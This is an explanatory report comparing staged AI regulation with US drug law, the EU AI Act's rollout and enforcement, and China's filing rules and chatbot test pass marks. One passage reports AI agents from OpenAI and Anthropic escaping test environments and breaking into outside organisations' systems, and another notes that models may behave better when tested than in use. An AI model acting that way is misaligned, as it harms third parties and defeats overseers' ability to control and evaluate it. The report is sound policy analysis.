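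Cavers thought that the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the bills introduced before the disaster, although the FDA would have had a sounder basis for seizing the drug. Four years of debate had not produced the Act's most important rule for drugs, the duty to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. That rule entered the legislation only after the deaths, first in a short Senate bill and then in a fuller House version that became part of the main bill. The FDA's *Part II* credits the public outcry with both the new rule and the bill's passage. Cavers had seldom doubted that some law would pass, so for him the disaster mattered mainly because it led to the safety rule.

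President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. It still let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not act on the application within 60 days.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that other firms sold in more than 40 countries, including to women with morning sickness. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with agency historian John Swann, describes how Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, reviewed the application. She found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research and returned the application as incomplete within the 60-day limit. The company complained to her superior, who supported her. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was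 safe in pregnancy.

Late that year a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962. Swann puts the number of birth defects worldwide at 8,000 to 10,000, and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts it above 10,000. Neither figure includes stillbirths. In the United States, the 1938 Act controlled drug sales much better than drug experiments. The country had about 17 cases. In about seven, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other ten or so came from the company's supposed clinical trial, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave thalidomide to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients.

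Meanwhile Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices. A former drug company executive told him that some heavily advertised products didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, and the industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it. In July 1962 he and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. Congress passed the amendments that October.

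The 1962 law's best-known requirement, that drugs be proven effective, was a poor match for the thalidomide scandal, which was about safety. The 1938 safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market. The effectiveness requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings on other drugs. The new controls on clinical trials, including patients' informed consent, were a more direct response to the scandal. Kefauver could use the scandal because he already had a bill. A legislature that starts drafting AI safety standards only after a disaster may write worse ones.

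Congress also acted before the science of clinical trials had settled. Steven Galson, then director of the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that controlled trials were still developing before 1962 and that many drugs on the market were ineffective for their labelled uses. The 1962 amendments required "adequate and well-controlled studies". They also made the FDA go back over every drug introduced since 1938, as the FDA's *Part III* notes. In this case a legal standard helped to create the methods for meeting it, which is a reason to doubt that AI standards should wait for mature tests.

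### Whether the 1906 Act helped or delayed the later laws

Cavers gives evidence for both answers. The drafters of 1933 worked mostly from suggestions by FDA officials, who knew from enforcing the 1906 Act where it failed. The agency also publicly displayed a collection of products that the Act allowed, which a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". It included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, and Banbar. Without the 1906 Act, there would have been no such collection, and no federal inspectors to search for the elixir in 1937.

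Cavers writes that the public did not know how little the 1906 Act protected them, and that successive administrations ignored criticism from the FDA itself. When a new bill came, its opponents said it would discard the court decisions interpreting the old Act. By Cavers's account, they expected some law to pass and wanted one narrow enough to leave their business alone while the public believed an acceptable law was in place. This directly supports the worry that a weak law relieves the pressure for a strong one. Veneration of Harvey Wiley, the chemist who had campaigned for the 1906 Act, may also have hindered reform. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* counts it among the problems facing reformers in 1933, and the FDA's own history lists his death in 1930 among the changes that led people to listen to the agency.

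Other obstacles had little to do with the 1906 Act. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue and mostly ignored or opposed the bill. The affected industries had businesses in every congressional district. Roosevelt gave other legislation priority. These obstacles would have slowed a strong first law too, so the label law can't be blamed for the whole 32-year delay.

The evidence that the Act helped is more concrete, but a stronger Act would also have created an agency and a record. Congress had already imposed something like pre-market control on vaccines in 1902, though labels may have been all it would accept for other drugs in 1906. That would justify the first law but not the long wait for the second. The 1906 Act contained nothing to shorten that wait, such as a review date or a finding that would oblige officials to start work on a safety standard.

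The compromises of 1938 also lasted a long time. Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties than the FDA and no comparable scientific staff. Congress did not move prescription drug advertising to the FDA until 1962.

### Whether AI could have an FDA

Several writers have asked whether frontier models should need approval before release, as new drugs do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws lessons for overseeing foundation models from the FDA, mainly from its regulation of medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concentrates on medicines and treats the agency as a source of lessons, not a road map. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell are more sceptical of the analogy, though they don't call an AI version impossible. Daniel Carpenter,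 a political scientist, has written a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines.

The events of 1937 show the appeal of pre-market review. Under the label law, people had to die before the government could show that anything was wrong. Pre-market review makes the company prove its product safe, as the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out. Carpenter and Ezell add that compulsory tests combined with a veto change how companies behave. A company tests more thoroughly when the regulator demands more evidence than the company would demand of itself. It also has a reason to deal honestly with the regulator, because its future profits depend on the next approval. This incentive would probably be at least as strong for AI developers, whose older models lose value quickly.

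The analogy is weakest on what a trial would measure. A company seeks approval of a drug for an intended use, such as controlling diabetes, and its trials measure an endpoint, an outcome that shows whether the drug works. A general model has no single use and so no obvious endpoint. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), FDA methods carry over most directly to finished applications, where somebody can check whether the product works safely for its purpose, and face "potentially intractable challenges" at the foundation-model layer. An AI tool for reading X-rays could go through something like a drug trial. The FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI.

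This objection is stronger against a 1962-style requirement than a 1938-style one. The pathogen trial described earlier has an endpoint, the share of novices who produce a workable plan, and a regulator could refuse a model that raised that share too far without knowing the model's other uses. But the trial covers only one of many dangers, and regulators can't entirely separate safety from benefit. Doctors accept side effects in a cancer drug that nobody would tolerate in a headache pill. Similarly, it is hard to judge how much risk a model's benefits justify if nobody can say what the model is for. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that officials should judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work.

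Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that drugs meet and frontier models mostly don't:

- A molecule stays the same, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Developers and users can alter a model through fine-tuning or by connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.
- Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Banks ran stress tests before 2008 without testing for a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers could make the same kind of mistake. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.
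- Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and a registered product, so a company can hardly hide one. An AI developer can run its tests in private. Companies that supply computing power might still notice a very large training run.
- A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model. Approval might therefore have to come before training, when there is nothing yet to test.

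Even the FDA struggles to enforce its testing rules after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Regulation created some of these conditions. Drug trials are visible partly because the law makes companies register the drugs they test, and drug companies have compliance departments because regulators require them to deal with the government. The lack of such arrangements in AI is therefore a weaker objection than the lack of reliable tests. Carpenter and Ezell treat the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the most important obstacle, along with the difficulty of enforcement.

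All of this suggests that governments should prepare before requiring approval, and even supporters of approval rules propose this. *Certified Safe* makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should pursue before applying approval rules to frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* argues that FDA-style documentation duties alone would be a large advance and would help governments enforce the law after a release. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could use lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, to learn how to define the product, test it and monitor its developers. They cite the drug laws as a precedent for this kind of learning, but deny that regulation naturally improves.

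They also see a danger in going step by step, because the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. American drug regulators learned from disasters that ended. In 1937 inspectors used sales slips to trace individual bottles and recovered most of the poison, but no inspector could recover a dangerous model once people around the world had copied it.

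## The European Union: all the layers in one act

The European Union put bans, disclosure duties, safety requirements and special rules for advanced models into a single statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. EU legislators agreed on all the steps at once and gave them different starting dates, whereas American drug law had needed a new act of Congress for each step. By December 2026, the duties for general-purpose models applied and the European Commission could enforce them, but the EU had postponed the design requirements for high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028.

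### How foundation models entered the act

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021 as a product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses. Systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would have to meet design requirements before going on sale.

Foundation models didn't fit easily into this scheme, because their developers don't know what customers will do with them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that would make developers of foundation models disclose, among other things, their training computation and each model's capabilities, foreseeable risks and test results. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments, and those governments were divided.

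Stanford CRFM described the deadlock in the last days of the talks, in late 2023. The Commission and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted two tiers, with stricter duties for the upper one. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Mistral AI, a French developer, complained loudly about the burden of compliance, while an association of small and medium-sized digital firms wanted rules for foundation models. Disclosure was the least disputed part. Stanford found transparency requirements in Parliament's text, the Spanish proposal and the paper from the three governments. They differed on how much more the law should require.

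Stanford's argument for rules rested partly on bargaining power. If the act regulated only finished applications, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would be responsible for the tool without knowing how the developer had trained the model, and the developer could refuse to tell it. Stanford also estimated the cost of disclosure and judged that 11 of 14 items would cost a developer very little, since developers already had the information. The other three were the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and an account of the risks and what the developer had done about them. The estimates were informal and left out lawyers' fees, and Stanford could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for the upper tier.

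### Google's case against tiers

Google set out the opposing view in October 2023 in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, arguing mainly that risk depends on what people use a model for. The act already regulated high-risk uses, so separate duties for the underlying technology would overlap with those rules and leave companies unsure which applied. Negotiators were considering extra duties for both "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale", and Google complained that nobody had identified a specific danger from the latter.

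Google also rejected the proposed ways of drawing the line between tiers. It argued that more training computation goes with more capability only if the model's architecture, training method and data stay the same, and that small models such as Mistral 7B had already performed surprisingly well. It also objected to counting users, because a model with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Finally, it argued that a compute threshold would treat two models with the same training computation alike, even if one had been carefully tested by its developer and the other had not.

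That example is weaker than it looks, because if the threshold triggers a duty to test, the careless developer has to do what the careful one has already done. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that banned models above the threshold.

Google proposed instead to classify models by how they perform in tests, much as regulators judge cars by crash tests rather than by how they are made. It conceded that such tests were not yet established and wanted voluntary codes to develop them. It also called compulsory outside red-teaming disproportionate, because testers had no settled methods, qualified people were scarce, and disclosure could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Developers could disclose their red-teaming methods and withhold the results, but a regulator would have learned little from the methods alone about where to set a limit.

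The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They dropped the separate category for systems at scale and kept two tiers for models. The act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. As Google had proposed, much of the detail went into a code of practice, but the duties behind the code are binding. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas the official in the American FRONTIER Act could only raise that act's threshold.

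### What the act requires

The act calls the company that puts a model or system on the market its "provider".

| Who must comply | Main duties | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Avoid prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring | Ban |
| Providers and users of chatbots and generative AI | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; label deepfakes; mark AI-generated content | Disclosure duty |
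| Providers of all general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Disclosure duty, mostly |
| Providers of models with systemic risk | In addition, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Process standard with a general duty to reduce risk |
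| Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks; control the quality of data; keep documentation; allow human oversight; make the system accurate, robust and secure | Minimum standard in general terms |

Providers of general-purpose models give most of their documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the model. They must publish only the summary of training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California, by contrast, makes the developer's safety framework public. The European rule can give regulators more information, because companies have less reason to leave out trade secrets, but it gives outside researchers less.

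According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of openly licensed models can skip some of the documentation if they meet certain conditions, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

Providers of those models must address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security reports that the Commission's examples are cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over AI, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The developer in the earlier pathogen example, whose model raised novices' success by 20 percentage points against a self-chosen limit of 25, would have to assess and reduce that risk, but no European rule sets a numerical limit. Unlike in California, the Commission can reject the developer's judgement.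 Its AI Office can demand the records, evaluate the model and order corrections. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, a broad safety duty under an active supervisor, and it depends just as heavily on the supervisor having a view on whether a 25-point limit is acceptable.

The high-risk requirements apply to systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III, including recruitment and some biometric identification. They also apply to AI safety components in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The requirements leave many details open. For instance, a recruitment tool must allow effective human oversight, but the act doesn't specify how many applications one person may supervise in an hour. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and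 Council, 2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, notes that among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body.

### What the code and the standards do for a provider

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in consultation with companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess its models' risks against its own criteria, and report to the AI Office. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have since made similar documents compulsory. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, one of which was among the loudest critics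 of the regulatory burden in 2023.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign must still comply with the law. Following the code is a recognised way for a provider to show that it meets its duties, but providers that don't follow it must show this by other means. The European Parliament and Council describe the code's legal effect as limited and specify that it gives no "presumption of conformity".

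A harmonised standard does give that presumption. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write such standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the act and, if so, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

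Suppose two companies sell recruitment tools. One follows a harmonised standard for checking training data. If an authority doubts that the data is good enough, it has to show what is wrong even though the company followed the standard. The other company lawfully designs its own checks, but it has to justify them itself and can't be sure that the authority will agree. Companies therefore want the standard before the duty begins. In practice the standard also settles much of what the act leaves open, so the people who write the standard have considerable power. Stanford CRFM warned in 2023 that a small group of industry participants might dominate the process.

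### The order in which the duties apply

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties; rules on chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
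| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I products |

Apart from the bans, this is roughly the sequence that supporters of disclosure-first legislation have in mind. The EU didn't need a new majority to adopt the later steps. Needing one was the main risk in the earlier example of the harm from waiting. But the lawmakers who would have had to pass a second law could still postpone the existing one, and they did so a few days before its main requirements were due.

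### How far late standards caused the delay

The standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a CEN-CENELEC timeline in the files of the Council of the EU. In the second quarter of 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk requirements were due to apply. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to adapt their products.

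In October 2025 the two bodies introduced a fast track that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional and temporary". If national members supported a draft at the public enquiry stage, the bodies would skip the formal vote and keep any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members of the technical committee had warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences.

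Only part of the work was ready by the original deadline. The standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its procedures, was furthest ahead. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the requirements would have started. The draft on risk management, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had only reached the enquiry stage in May.

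The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists missing standards among its reasons for proposing the postponement, along with missing guidance and compliance tools, and delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The final law repeats most of these reasons and adds the lack of "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The standards bodies were therefore only partly responsible. National governments hadn't set up their authorities on time, and the Commission hadn't prepared a substitute for the standards. The documents don't show that late standards alone made the 16-month delay for Annex III necessary.

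The Commission did not compare the delay with other options. It could have written temporary specifications, or kept the documentation duties on schedule and postponed only the requirements that most needed a standard. It published no impact assessment for the proposal, saying that the changes were technical and left no alternatives that could be meaningfully tested. It did estimate that the whole package, which it presented as part of a campaign to cut burdens on business, would save €297 million to €433 million.

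The EU's data protection authorities made a similar point in a joint opinion of January 2026. They were concerned about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Digital-rights groups, including the European network EDRi, attacked the wider package as a rollback of protections. Supporters of the delay reasonably answered that a company that built its own compliance system in 2026 might have had to pay to rebuild it once the standards appeared. That argument is much less convincing for simple duties to keep or publish information.

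The Commission first proposed start dates that depended on when standards or other support became available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Annex III requirements would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and no later than December 2027. The Annex I requirements would have applied twelve months after the confirmation, and no later than August 2028. Parliament and the Council made these latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies gained certainty, and slow work on standards can no longer delay the start by itself, but the requirements also can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

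The delay gives companies 16 more months to obtain exemptions that will outlast it. The requirements don't apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, lawfully selling one unit before that date exempts further units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged design to private employers indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

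The Omnibus weakened some duties, but providers must still register a system used in a high-risk area even if they consider it low-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement, but legislators kept it in a simpler form because they considered it crucial for public accountability.

The legislators also added a minimum standard. From 2 December 2026 nobody may sell a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. There was no harmonised standard for these safeguards. Under the recitals, which explain the legislators' intentions, their adequacy depends on the state of the art and on whether they demonstrably work. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social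 network X after such images, made with its AI tool Grok, appeared there. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines when the ban took effect. Missing guidance had helped justify postponing the high-risk requirements, but it didn't delay this ban. A narrow, widely condemned harm is easier to regulate without a technical standard than bias in recruitment software, and the political pressure was also much greater.

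The Omnibus came so late that companies that had prepared on time for the August deadline had already spent money that those betting on a delay had not. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

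The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. In 2025 the Commission estimated that its additional work under the Omnibus alone would need 53 full-time staff.

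The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Google had argued in 2023 against compulsory outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, now describes such testing as a duty for very capable models.

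The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab 48 points out that a request doesn't establish a breach, and some of the models may be old enough to have until August 2027. Even so, the number is large for a duty that had applied to new models for a year, which suggests that many companies won't disclose on time when nobody can yet penalise them. Stanford had also expected training data to be one of the few items that developers would lose something by disclosing, partly because revealing its sources might expose them to lawsuits.

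The office's hardest case so far concerns incidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

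The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 6 November it asked more specifically how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company can report only the incidents it notices, so a reporting duty provides little evidence unless companies must also monitor for incidents.

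On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, which had arrived on 24 November. It had fined neither company.

Any proceedings will have to address a dispute over when the act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting its reach. The act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official responded, in a statement published in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's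 sources suggested another basis for applying the act, that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The difficulty arises because the act grew out of product-safety law, which mostly regulates what companies sell. A faulty lift can't injure the public while still in the factory, but these agents attacked other organisations during tests. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, a provider could cause this kind of harm before releasing a model and still meet every duty that begins at release.

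## China: filing and labelling rules followed by technical standards

China has no general AI statute, whereas the European Union passed one and then waited for the standards that would give it detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has issued narrow rules one at a time with other ministries and required companies to file information about their services. A standards committee published numerical tests about six months after the rules on generative AI took effect. Standards have followed disclosure duties faster in China than anywhere else so far, although the tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say.

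### The layers in order

| Date | Document | Main duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force 1 March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | File details of the algorithm and a self-assessment | Binding ministry rule |
| In force 10 January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | Label content that could mislead the public; file the algorithm | Binding ministry rule |
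| In force 15 August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Carry out a security assessment and file | Binding ministry rule |
| Released 29 February 2024 | TC260-003 | Assess the service against set tests | Technical document used in filing |
| In force 1 September 2025 | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Binding ministry rule with a mandatory standard |
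| In force 1 November 2025 | GB/T 45654 | Much the same tests as TC260-003 | Recommended national standard |

The 2022 provisions created the filing system that the later rules use. They cover the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. A company must file within ten working days of launching a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The system doesn't depend on computing power. The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a small public chatbot can fall under the system, while a very capable model that a company uses only internally does not.

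Filing for generative AI goes further than disclosure, and it works much like a licence if a company needs approval to restart a service. In 2025 the Shanghai branch of the regulator acted against companies that had skipped the security assessment or lacked safeguards against prohibited content. According to Geopolitechs (2025), officials had already ordered the services offline, and three companies had restarted them without approval. One site had cloned a user's voice without consent, and another let users generate guides to exposing people's private information. Geopolitechs calls the action the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic AI firms under the interim measures.

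### The tests and their pass marks

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a cybersecurity standards body, wrote the first set of tests, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. Its appendix lists 31 risks, and an answer or a piece of training data fails if it contains any of them.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
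|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
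| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company tests the model's answers three times, once with human reviewers, once with a list of forbidden keywords, and once with a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). If the reviewers find a listed risk in 80 of 1,000 answers, the model scores 92% and passes. If they find 101 such answers, it fails.

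A company could pass the answer test with a chatbot that refuses every question about politics, so one of the two refusal tests uses questions the chatbot should answer. These must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, and a chatbot that refuses more than 15 out of 300 fails. American and European lawmakers could use a similar test for dangerous subjects such as biology, where a crude filter would also block students and doctors.

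These are performance standards, but TC260-003 also contains design requirements, such as a keyword list that should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

The pass mark for answers has a serious weakness because it is an average over all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that answered all of those badly and everything else well would still score about 97.5%. Chance is a smaller problem, but a model that would answer 89% of the questions in a very large bank well would still pass the human check about one time in six.

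Companies also write their own test questions. TC260-003 sets the number and the subjects but not the difficulty, so a company that wants to launch has a reason to choose easy ones. The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but has no instruction to keep the practice questions out of the final test. The Chinese pass marks are stricter on paper than a safety framework whose limits the developer chooses, but the developer still controls much of the measurement.

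### What is mandatory and what works through filing

The interim measures make the security assessment and the filing compulsory but set no numerical thresholds for them. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for the assessment required by Article 17 of the measures. Under TC260-003, companies are to assess themselves against its tests when they file and submit the report. A company that ignores the document breaks no statute, but it still has to persuade the office handling its filing to accept it.

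For each provision of TC260's requirements, the company reports that its service conforms, that it doesn't, or that the provision doesn't apply. If the service doesn't conform, the company can show that another method is equally safe or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later. A service that misses one pass mark "partially" meets the requirements, and TC260 sets no automatic ban for that result. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they knew nothing.

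TC260-003 gives more weight to its pass marks than to the sizes of its question banks. It uses "shall" for the pass marks and "should" for the sizes, and it defines "should" as a recommendation that doesn't affect the overall result.

The 2025 standard has a higher official status than TC260-003 but fewer fixed requirements. A standards catalogue, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended", whereas the labelling standard that took effect two months earlier is mandatory. The main text of the 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit on bad training sources and the 90% pass mark for answers, but the other numbers and the list of risks moved to an appendix "for reference". TC260-003 required companies to act against anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, and the new standard lets each company set the number. An official can still ask for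 the old figures, so it is hard to tell from the text how much changed in practice.

China's legislature has reviewed a similar use of recommended standards outside AI. Changhao (2026), in *2025 Recording & Review Report*, describes a Chongqing regulation that required railway operators to follow the city's standards for signs. Citizens objected that such local standards can't be binding. The legislature's review office agreed that the regulation could be read as making them mandatory, and recommended that Chongqing interpret it in line with the national law on standards. An AI company could make the same argument if an official rejected its filing solely for not meeting a number in a recommended standard, but it would be arguing with the agency whose acceptance it needs.

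There is little public evidence on how strictly officials apply the pass marks. The Shanghai cases concerned missing assessments and safeguards, not models that had scored below a pass mark. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated both documents, considers it unclear whether the national standard's stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

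### Whether these are safety standards

The tests are minimum standards, but most of what they protect is different from what people mean by frontier safety.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. TC260 recommends at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The first two groups therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions assigned to particular risks.

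TC260-003 tells companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in chapter four, and the assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so companies don't have to report a result for it. The main text of the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

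If the model in the earlier pathogen example explained how to grow a dangerous virus, a Chinese reviewer might reject the answer because it endangers national security or breaks another law. But that would count as only one bad answer in 1,000, and the pass mark allows 100. That allowance makes sense for insults but not for working instructions for a weapon. The test also doesn't measure whether novices do better with the model than without it.

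Some of the process requirements would be useful for frontier models too. The national standard requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for attacks on the model, and repeat the safety assessment after an important update. But these duties apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover a dangerous model that a company is still testing.

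China could write its standards quickly partly because it already had rules on their subject. The regulator had a list of 11 kinds of illegal and nine kinds of unhealthy online content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers a draft of TC260-003, found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched those older rules. The committee had to turn a settled list into a test, whereas no equally settled list of dangerous capabilities exists. The committee could also learn directly from companies, because Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud company helped draft TC260-003 and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard.

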